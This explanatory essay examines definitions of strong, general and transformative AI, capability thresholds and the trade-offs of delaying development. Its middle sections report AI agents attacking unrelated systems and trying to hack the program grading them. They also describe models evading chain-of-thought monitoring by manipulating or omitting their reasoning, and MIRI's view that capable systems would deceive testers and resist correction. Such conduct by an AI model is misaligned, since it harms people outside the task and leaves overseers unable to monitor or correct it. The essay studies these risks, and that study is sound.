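# Strong AI as a Threshold: How Researchers Define Transformative and Dangerous Capability, and What Reaching It Is Meant to Trigger

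## What "strong AI" means and what a threshold is

In arguments about catastrophic risk, strong AI means artificial intelligence capable enough to transform society and, through the same abilities, to cause a catastrophe. Many of these arguments rely on a threshold, a level of ability above which AI systems could do irreversible harm and below which they call for ordinary care. The conclusion is that developers and governments should change course before anyone builds a system that strong. These arguments therefore depend heavily on where the threshold lies and how people would recognise it.

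Neither the phrase "strong AI" nor the level of capability it refers to has a settled meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Three of the definitions are for "strong AI", and the oldest of these has nothing to do with danger.

### Searle's claim about minds

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the view that a computer running the right program has a mind. On this view, the computer literally understands things, and its program also explains how people understand them. Searle contrasted this with weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing psychological theories.

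Searle argues against the strong view with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself, unable to read Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. People outside send in questions about a story, and he follows the rules to send back answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Twenty-seven researchers published comments alongside the article, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, and the dispute continues.

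Researchers can assess whether an AI is dangerous without settling whether it understands anything. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's and asks what lies behind them. If the slips of paper asked for a way into a hospital's computer network, correct instructions would work for whoever collected them, even if nobody in the room had understood a word. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly through behaviour, arguing that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

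Searle disagreed. In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book warning about machines far more capable than people, he argued that a maliciously motivated machine would need real malice, which requires consciousness. He concluded that the prospect of such computers killing us "all by themselves" is "not a real danger." *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes that passage alongside critics' replies. For one of those critics, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the concern is simply a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions. Such a machine could pursue a badly specified objective very effectively, and would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources along the way.

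In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström grants Searle's whole Chinese room argument but denies that it rules out an uprising. Searle had conceded that a program on a silicon chip might duplicate all of a brain's outward behaviour. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function like desires, which Häggström calls z-desires (z for zombie). Chess programs already have them. A program that tunes itself over many fast games may develop a habit of doubling its rooks on one file, though no programmer told it to, and this affects its opponent in the same way whether or not the desire behind it is real.

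Häggström's argument is stronger, and Searle concedes much of the point in his own review, where he finds it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill every human in sight. MIRI allowed that an AI might still need something like human consciousness before it could plan as well as people do. That would make strong AI harder to build, but no safer once built.

### From a kind of mind to a level of ability

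By 2005 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using the phrase in a different sense. A *Forbes* article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) defines "strong" AI as "machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence." In a longer extract published by IEET, Kurzweil contrasted it with "narrow" AI, which equals or exceeds people at specific tasks such as landing aircraft or routing email. This sense lends itself to engineering estimates, and Kurzweil made his without considering whether the machine would have a mind. He estimated that a functional equivalent of the brain needed about 10 quadrillion calculations a second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing by around 2020.

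Because "strong AI" had two meanings, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which kept the idea separate from Searle's, according to a summary by Proulx (2007). Maas finds that "strong AI" has since fallen out of favour, while the rise of generative AI has revived interest in AGI. People who still use the older phrase often mean AGI or human-level AI, as the introductory site AISafety.info notes, and one definition in Maas's collection covers both AGI and superintelligence. That range is very wide. Chalmers's scale starts at the intelligence of an average person and places superintelligence at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

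Writers on risk focus more on what would follow from building a machine than on how closely it resembles a person. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports the view of the institute's research scientists that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems would probably seek power in pursuit of their goals, which could end in catastrophe. Catastrophe here means harm to at least a whole society, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over events, with extinction as the extreme case. The hoped-for benefits come from the same abilities. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the possible dangers.

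In this use, "strong" describes how consequential a system is, and a system can reach the required level without matching people in every area. AISafety.info describes a program so good at hacking that nobody can shut it down or remove it from the internet. The program is narrow AI by Kurzweil's definition, but its consequences may well put it past the threshold.

### Capability, tendency and effect

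A system's danger depends on more than its ability. MIRI's 2015 article gives the example of someone trapped on a giant chessboard, about to be crushed by a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov. That person has reason to care about both which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Chalmers also takes circumstances into account, writing that someone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable conditions.

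These ideas give three separate questions to ask about an AI model:

- Capability is what the model can do when people equip it well and try hard to get the result.
- Tendency is what it actually does, out of all the things it could do, in the situations it meets.
- Effect is what happens in the world once people deploy it, which depends also on who uses it, what they connect it to and what defences stand in the way.

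A model might be able to find a flaw in a water company's control software but refuse nearly every request to look for one. Even when it agrees, it might do no damage because engineers have already fixed the flaw. A much less capable system can still do serious damage. In 2012, as MIRI recounts, faulty code in the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, a Wall Street firm, made millions of unintended trades and lost $440 million in forty-five minutes. Those algorithms had little capability by any standard used for AI today, but they had direct access to the market and permission to trade.

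Knight Capital's code is a simple example of what researchers now call misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Misalignment is a fault in a model's tendencies. Misuse can happen without this fault, since a model that does exactly what its user asks can still be dangerous if the user means harm. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as monitoring, limits on access, or security against theft. Most safeguards act on the model's tendencies or effects without changing its capability.

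Thresholds for AI mostly concern capability because developers can test what a model is able to do before they release it. Its effects appear only after release, and its tendencies may change with a new prompt or a little more training. However, a capability threshold will catch some models that would never have hurt anyone, and it will miss a weak system that could cause harm because someone has connected it to something important.

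Even capability has no sharp boundary. Chalmers concedes that it can be unclear whether circumstances stop a being from using a capacity or mean it never had one, and gives limited resources as an example. Whether a model "can" do something that would take a thousand times its usual compute is partly a matter of convention.

Most of this attention goes to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Maas also records competing definitions of this term. One sets the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, for example 10^26 operations. Another includes only models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. If the frontier is the highest capability of the time, it moves with every major release, so being a frontier model does not show whether a model could cause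 a catastrophe.

### Milestones, thresholds and triggers

Suppose hydrologists forecast that a river will pass five metres at a town's bridge some time in the next twenty years. Five metres is then a milestone, and reaching it requires no action beyond checking the forecast. If the town council declares that the low-lying streets must be empty at five metres, that level becomes a threshold. A trigger is the rule that links the threshold to an action, such as a standing order for police to go from door to door when the water reaches that level.

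Much of the discussion about when advanced AI will arrive concerns milestones. A 2013 survey, which MIRI cites, asked the most cited authors in AI when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers gave a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. No one had committed to doing anything when the milestone was reached. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said that something must change. It has to be more precise than a milestone because people need to recognise it in time to act, whereas a forecast can be useful even if people recognise the event only in hindsight.

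A usable threshold meets three requirements: it must track the danger, be detectable before the harm, and have a definite action attached. For the town's five-metre mark, this means that the height of the water at the bridge has to track the danger to the houses. Someone has to be able to see the river reach the mark hours before it reaches the front doors. And the council has to have tied the mark to an action that somebody has the authority and the means to carry out.

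A threshold that tracks danger when it is set may stop doing so as conditions change. Maas calls the legal version of this "governance misspecification", in which a law's chosen proxy diverges from its purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined as those capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials revised the figure six times within a decade, but the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. The Outer Space Treaty failed in a different way, through a gap in its wording. It banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, orbiting.

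Detecting the danger before the harm may be the hardest requirement for an AI threshold to meet. Maas mentions a proposal that people should be able to tell whether a model meets a legal definition before it is deployed, and ideally before it is developed. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doubts that the most important answers will come in time, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. A town can use records of earlier floods to decide what water level should trigger an evacuation, but no such records exist for strong AI. A lower threshold leaves more time to respond, but it might cause so many false alarms that people start to ignore it. A threshold set at full equality with people could come far too late. AISafety.info expects AI to be vastly superhuman at some important tasks well before it reaches human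 level at all of them, and the harm could come from one of those superhuman abilities.

Public statements often come close to specifying a trigger for action without doing so. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that AI labs may need to slow down when they can no longer confidently demonstrate that their systems are safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). His statement pairs a condition with an action, but "may need to" doesn't commit any lab to slowing down. In late 2025, more than 1,000 experts and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with strong public support, as The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports. Under such a rule,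 developers would stop by default and need evidence of safety to continue. This would remove the need to spot the danger at the last moment, but someone would still have to decide which projects count as work on superintelligence.

People who accept all three requirements still put the threshold in different places, depending on which danger or change they have in mind. Their definitions fall into four families. The first is based on effects on society (transformative AI), and the second on comparison with people (AGI and superintelligence). The third is based on the ability to automate AI research, up to a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", in the words of the AI company Anthropic, as quoted by The Journal. The fourth is based on specific dangerous abilities, the kind that companies write into their safety frameworks.

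## The argument for acting before strong AI arrives

The case for changing course early has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build strong AI, and may do so soon.
2. Strong AI would bring very large benefits.
3. The abilities behind those benefits are also enough to cause a catastrophe, through misuse or misalignment.
4. Nobody has shown that present safeguards are adequate.
5. People can recognise the approach of strong AI in time to act.
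6. So developers should change what they do before it arrives.

The change could be anything from tighter security and longer testing to a halt in training. Someone could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because acting early has drawbacks. It may delay cures or let a rival take the lead. The conclusion follows only if those drawbacks are smaller than the risk that acting early removes, and much of the disagreement is about that unstated assumption.

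### Slow adoption and fast attacks

Some of the people who build frontier models accept premise 1. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that if development continues on its current path, the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the past three. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), reports that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Both men have products to sell, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype. But both also argue that the industry, including their own companies, should be ready to slow down, which is an unusual argument for someone selling a product.

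*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, makes the best-known objection, which is that AI is improving fast but will not change the world quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still transform society. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's internal tests but missed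 two thirds of cases in hospitals. On this view, even a sudden advance in the laboratory would take decades to spread through the economy. That would leave time for ordinary regulation, and drastic measures against superintelligence would do more harm than good.

The economy has so far behaved much as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) notes that even Derek Thompson, a writer who disagrees with them about risk, accepts this part of their case. Growth has been average, unemployment is below five percent, and employment is rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

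Slow adoption helps much less against attacks. A hospital might take ten years to adopt an AI system, while a criminal gang could use the same model to attack it the day the model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can skip slow organisational change, so their case on misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

Slow adoption also does little to restrain a lab that uses its models for its own research, since it needs no outside customers. Narayanan's position on this has changed. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human input, would be no exception to the usual slow pattern. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) was defending the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity,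 and he gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In a later note, he wrote that a fully closed loop could break the human control that he otherwise expects to last. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both the slow spread of advanced AI and the speed limits on its progress. The normal-technology view therefore gives good reason to doubt a sudden collapse in employment, but much weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe.

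### Why the benefit and the harm are hard to separate

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and that he survived a cancer doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the same essay, he names risks he takes seriously, including losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and severe economic disruption. Pachocki also hopes for new therapies and broad material abundance, but fears that nobody is prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly.

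The search for software flaws shows why it is difficult for developers to build useful abilities without dangerous ones. A model reads a program's code and looks for a case that the programmer forgot, such as a message longer than the space reserved for it. It sends the program such a message, observes the crash, and works out what the crash makes possible, for instance whether a stranger could use it to run commands on the machine. A defender and an attacker need exactly the same work up to this point, after which the defender writes a repair and the attacker writes a tool for breaking in.

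If developers removed this ability from a model, defenders would lose it too. Developers could instead train the model to help only defenders, but that would require identifying who was asking. A hospital's own engineer and a thief with a copy of the hospital's code can type the same request.

Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by the history of earlier bug-finding tools. Fuzzers, which feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks, have for years been far better than unaided people at finding flaws. Anyone can download them, yet they have become core tools of defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. But the transition was rough, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

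An attacker can also use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a repair protects only the machines whose owners have installed it. Defenders therefore benefit from a head start, which someone has to arrange before the model is widely available. For this reason, even Kapoor and Narayanan, two prominent sceptics, see some value in testing models before release.

In biology the knowledge overlaps in a similar way, but an attacker who gets an answer from the model still needs materials, specialised equipment and hands-on skill. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the defences at that stage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Such measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, which makes premise 3 less certain for biology than for software.

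Another objection is that narrow systems, such as the hacking program that nobody can shut down, may become dangerous before strong AI does. Pachocki agrees that an AI need not surpass people at everything to be very dangerous. This undermines the pairing of premises 2 and 3, because a model might become superb at breaking into computers years before any model can cure cancer. The world would then face the danger before receiving most of the benefit. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for separate abilities rather than a single threshold for AI as a whole.

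### How much power counts as catastrophic

Older arguments about AI risk often imagined one system pulling ahead of everyone else. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If the argument needed a system that powerful, premise 3 would be easy to dispute, because armies, rival AI systems and people able to cut its power would all be obstacles.

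The argument also works with a weaker standard proposed by the researcher Kaj Sotala, a "major strategic advantage", which means enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A small country with a dozen nuclear warheads could kill millions of people, even though it could never conquer the world. An AI system, or a group of people using one, would be in a similar position if it could spread a new disease or shut down a continent's power grids for a winter.

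A recent incident gives some idea of how far AI is from that level. Amodei describes the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, named after the AI lab and a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would fall far short of world domination. It might not count as a catastrophe in the sense used here unless hospitals and water systems also failed, but it would be uncomfortably close to one.

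The danger arrives earlier under the weaker standard, which is the ability to wreck a large part of the world rather than dominate it. More parties can also pose it, because any number could have that ability at once, while only one can be in a position to dominate. Safeguards at the leading lab are then not enough, since the lab in tenth place, or whoever steals its model, could also do the damage.

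The weaker standard does make the familiar story of an AI seizing power less convincing. A misaligned system that could cause a disaster but could not survive the response would have a reason to hold back, much as the small nuclear state does. Misuse and recklessness are the more obvious dangers, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved very recklessly.

### What present safeguards can do

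Premise 4 is only that nobody has shown the safeguards to be adequate, so they may still turn out to be fine. Pachocki goes a little further, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

His main evidence concerns OpenAI's favoured safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI monitors those steps for bad plans. It tries not to reward or punish what appears there, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide such plans. Pachocki reports that this works less and less well because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their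 reasoning down.

Developers can reward a model for following a written set of principles, but the model may not follow them in situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Pachocki, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had learned. He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he doubts whether alignment will improve fast enough to keep up with capability.

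MIRI is much more pessimistic and holds that nobody can build a safe superintelligence with anything like present methods. Its researchers argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that training shapes a system's behavior without determining its goals. Similarly, natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar, which served that purpose until they invented junk food. Training against dangerous-looking thoughts may only teach a model to hide them. Many of the problems would also first appear in a system already strong enough to resist correction, so developers would have to solve them on the first try. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. They think safe methods exist in principle, but see them as a long-term hope.

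Much of the disagreement is about whether lessons from today's models will hold for much stronger ones. Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into what goes wrong and how to fix it, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If MIRI is right that the lessons won't hold, another year or two of the same methods would achieve little, and the sensible response is to stop. Both sides expect some success with today's models, so that success can't settle the disagreement.

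Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object that all this puts too much weight on the model. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want to make resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, central. This seems right for a wave of cyberattacks, since backups and faster repairs would help whatever tools the attacker used. It is harder to say what recovery would mean if people could no longer correct or switch off a system.

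### Smooth progress and the missing line

AI capability often grows smoothly, with no clear moment at which strong AI "arrives", but people can still choose a level at which to stop, as long as they set it early enough. This answers a common objection to premise 5, that smooth growth leaves no line to stop at. Drivers get gradually worse with each drink, and a legal alcohol limit is still useful even though nothing special happens in the body at that exact figure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, models the best moment to launch a superintelligent system. He concedes that there may be no single launch and that advances may come through many small deployments, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply.

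Smooth growth might even help, because weaker models would show milder versions of the danger first. But growth that is smooth as computing power increases can still happen suddenly in calendar time. MIRI points to the board game Go, where programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. Its researchers also warn that the first models to show a dangerous skill, such as deceiving their testers, will be bad at it, so observers may decide the skill is harmless. They see no reliable way to spot early warning signs with present methods. Pachocki adds that as AI passes people on more measures, it is becoming harder to tell exactly how capable it is.

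If premise 5 is false, there is still a case for caution, because people who cannot tell how close a danger is have a reason to stop sooner. But stopping sooner means giving up more and may achieve less. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about those risks. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A later pause gives researchers more to study, but an earlier one is safer. How long people can safely wait depends on how well they can see strong AI coming.

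### What a delay costs

The people who would gain most from strong AI include those who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom notes, so a year's delay covers about 62 million deaths, some of which strong AI might have prevented. A delay is worth this cost when

fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss if it happens > benefits forgone.

The figures in this example are invented, apart from the death rate. Suppose that strong AI would prevent half of all deaths each year, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a one-year delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. The delay would then save 160 million lives on average, but 31 million people would die whom strong AI would have saved. Changing one or two of these figures can make the delay lose more lives than it saves.

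| Illustrative case | Fall in probability | Deaths in a catastrophe | Expected deaths avoided | Lives lost to the delay | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 points | 8 billion | 160 million | 31 million | Yes |
| Safety research achieves little | 0.3 points | 8 billion | 24 million | 31 million | No |
| Catastrophe is smaller | 2 points | 100 million | 2 million | 31 million | No |
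| Little safety progress, and AI prevents only 1 death in 20 | 0.3 points | 8 billion | 24 million | 3 million | Yes |

Premise 3 is easier to accept under the weaker standard of power, which requires only a major strategic advantage. But a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, as in the third case, justifies far less delay than extinction does. Someone who uses the weaker standard to establish the danger cannot use the figures for extinction to justify the delay.

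The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a proper model of the trade-off. In its simplest version, society can run an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a fixed risk of extinction for each year of use. It should keep the AI running as long as

g/δ > v(c),

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of a person's consumption. In the United States v(c) is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. With a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should start. At 2% it is 5, already below 6, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, and few people would claim to know which is closer to the truth.

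In Jones's model, people value life more as they grow richer, so at some point society should stop running the AI. When it should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists express as a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. With a coefficient of 2, it runs the AI for four and a half years, becomes 57% richer and accepts a 4% chance.

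The acceptable risk also rises if AI lengthens lives. In a second version of his model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk at the start. With a coefficient of 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth. Even infinite consumption raises that limit only to 7.1%, because someone who already has plenty gains little from more. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because a lower risk of ordinary death can directly offset a higher risk of extinction. This may explain why two economists' models can reach such different conclusions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that, with realistic risk aversion, society should avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is almost completely safe. An enthusiast who expects AI to defeat ageing is weighing the risk against longer life as well as higher consumption.

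Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his example, people have an average of 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by holding death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately, with probability x of killing everyone, would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be about 33%. Bostrom does not recommend accepting any risk below these break-even points, since waiting might make the launch safer.

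The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how long to wait before launch under the same assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If safety work halves it each year, the best delay is 2.6 years. With no safety progress, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die during the wait and the risk wouldn't fall. In the model, never launching is best only if the starting risk is as high as 99%.

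Bostrom counts only people alive now and leaves future generations to other work. If future lives count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a longer delay can be worthwhile. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom's advice on timing also conflicts with the argument for acting before strong AI arrives. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers will learn fastest from the real system. That plan works only if the system does no serious harm while they study it. MIRI expects a capable system with the wrong goal to resist any attempt to change it, and in that case the pause would begin too late.

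The newest models include safety research directly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, starts from a scenario in which full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. This path carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In his alternative, a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats the original path of development. Because computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, a lab that starts a year late can repeat the same research with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, leaving the rest for safety and customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

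These numbers come from forecasters' judgments, and the result depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan finds that if the true value is below 57% of the one he assumes, no policy can both keep the monthly risk under his ceiling and limit the delay to a year. A regulator would have to write the rules without knowing whether the true value is that low.

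### Rivals who keep going

Gan's one-year limit represents the time a rival would need to catch up, and many people see that rival as the strongest reason against any delay. Amodei, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), has called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He favours going more slowly instead, but China described the American labs' calls to pace development as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

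The sum should use the fall in probability for the whole world. If one careful lab stops and three careless ones carry on, the risk may not fall and could even rise. But this objection applies only to changes that give up a lab's lead. Better protection against theft helps preserve that lead, and a lab that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on testing. The objection also assumes that whoever builds strong AI first will be able to control it. If premise 4 is true, they may not be able to, and coming first is much less valuable. In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), racing ends in a global catastrophe 80% of the time.

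Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Such an agreement would become harder to sustain as computing power grew. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the catch-up time falls from 12 months when a pause begins to less than six months after two years of full compliance.

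## Transformative AI, defined by its effects on society

Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that brings about a transition in society "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

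Karnofsky defined transformative AI by its effects rather than its likeness to humans because he was deciding what a charitable funder should work on. For any cause, he wanted to know how many people it could affect and how deeply, so he compared AI with the most significant developments in history. He counted two developments on the largest scale in about 10,000 years, and thought new technologies and ideas had largely driven both.

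He also wanted a broad term. He thought an AGI or a superintelligence would probably be transformative, but a system with far fewer abilities could be too. For example, an AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it could do few other jobs.

### Karnofsky's three conditions

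The rough definition leaves a great deal to judgment, so Karnofsky added a more detailed one. An AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- Science: it could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- Jobs: it could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of all wages, unaided and for about what employers would pay people.
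- AI-centred technology: it is itself the main driver of such a transition, perhaps as a system of surveillance or autonomous weapons.

People could check only the jobs condition in advance. They could give the AI the tasks and compare its results and costs with those of human workers before anyone had lost a job. The best-known definition by effects therefore includes a test of capability. The science condition also requires an ability, but it depends on a verdict that historians might take decades to reach. Surveillance or weapons would qualify only once they had changed the world. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks an AI that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one.

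### How large a change

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition took it to mean something much smaller, perhaps because of talk about a "fourth industrial revolution". To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the original industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The supposed second and third industrial revolutions were also much smaller by these measures, so a fourth of the same size would not qualify as transformative.

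Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt with the confusion by dividing the term into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", which they define as change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. Electricity is an example, because removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that many people would die. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

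- Narrowly transformative AI irreversibly changes one part of society, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Swarms of autonomous drones might do this.
- Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One candidate is software that people operate by talking to it.
- Radically transformative AI also changes the measures of human progress as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A collection of systems that together replaced most current jobs might reach this level.

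Karnofsky uses "transformative" only for changes at the top level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, while they also use it for smaller changes. They would therefore call the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to electricity transformative, but Karnofsky would not.

The levels are a poor guide to danger. Nuclear weapons are the model for the lowest level because they changed only a few areas of life, yet they could kill hundreds of millions of people. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that AI could skip the lower levels, with a sudden advance bringing radical change before any smaller changes had alerted people to it.

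### Growth, profits and jobs

Economic tests use a numerical threshold instead of a comparison with history. The most common is a tenfold increase in the growth rate of world output, from around 3% a year to 30%, which economists call explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) found it plausible that AI able to broadly replace human labour would cause explosive growth, but thought that high confidence was unwarranted.

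If output grows by a fraction r each year, the time it takes to double is

ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03). At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3) and would be about 400 times larger after 23 years.

Some business leaders have set lower bars, usually for AGI. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a nonprofit that tests AI models, cites one from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, of 10% annual world economic growth, a rate at which output doubles about every seven years. The guide also cites a profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, question whether "generate" means that the AI itself has to create new economic value. If ordinary profit from sales is enough,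 a company might pass the test just by selling a decent product for long enough.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers a test based on jobs. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he describes an "economic Turing test", which he did not invent. An employer tries out an agent for one to three months without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that job. Mann would repeat this over a representative "basket" of jobs, much as statisticians use a basket of goods to measure inflation. He would call AI transformative once it passes for about half of the jobs, weighted by money, though he says the exact figure doesn't matter much.

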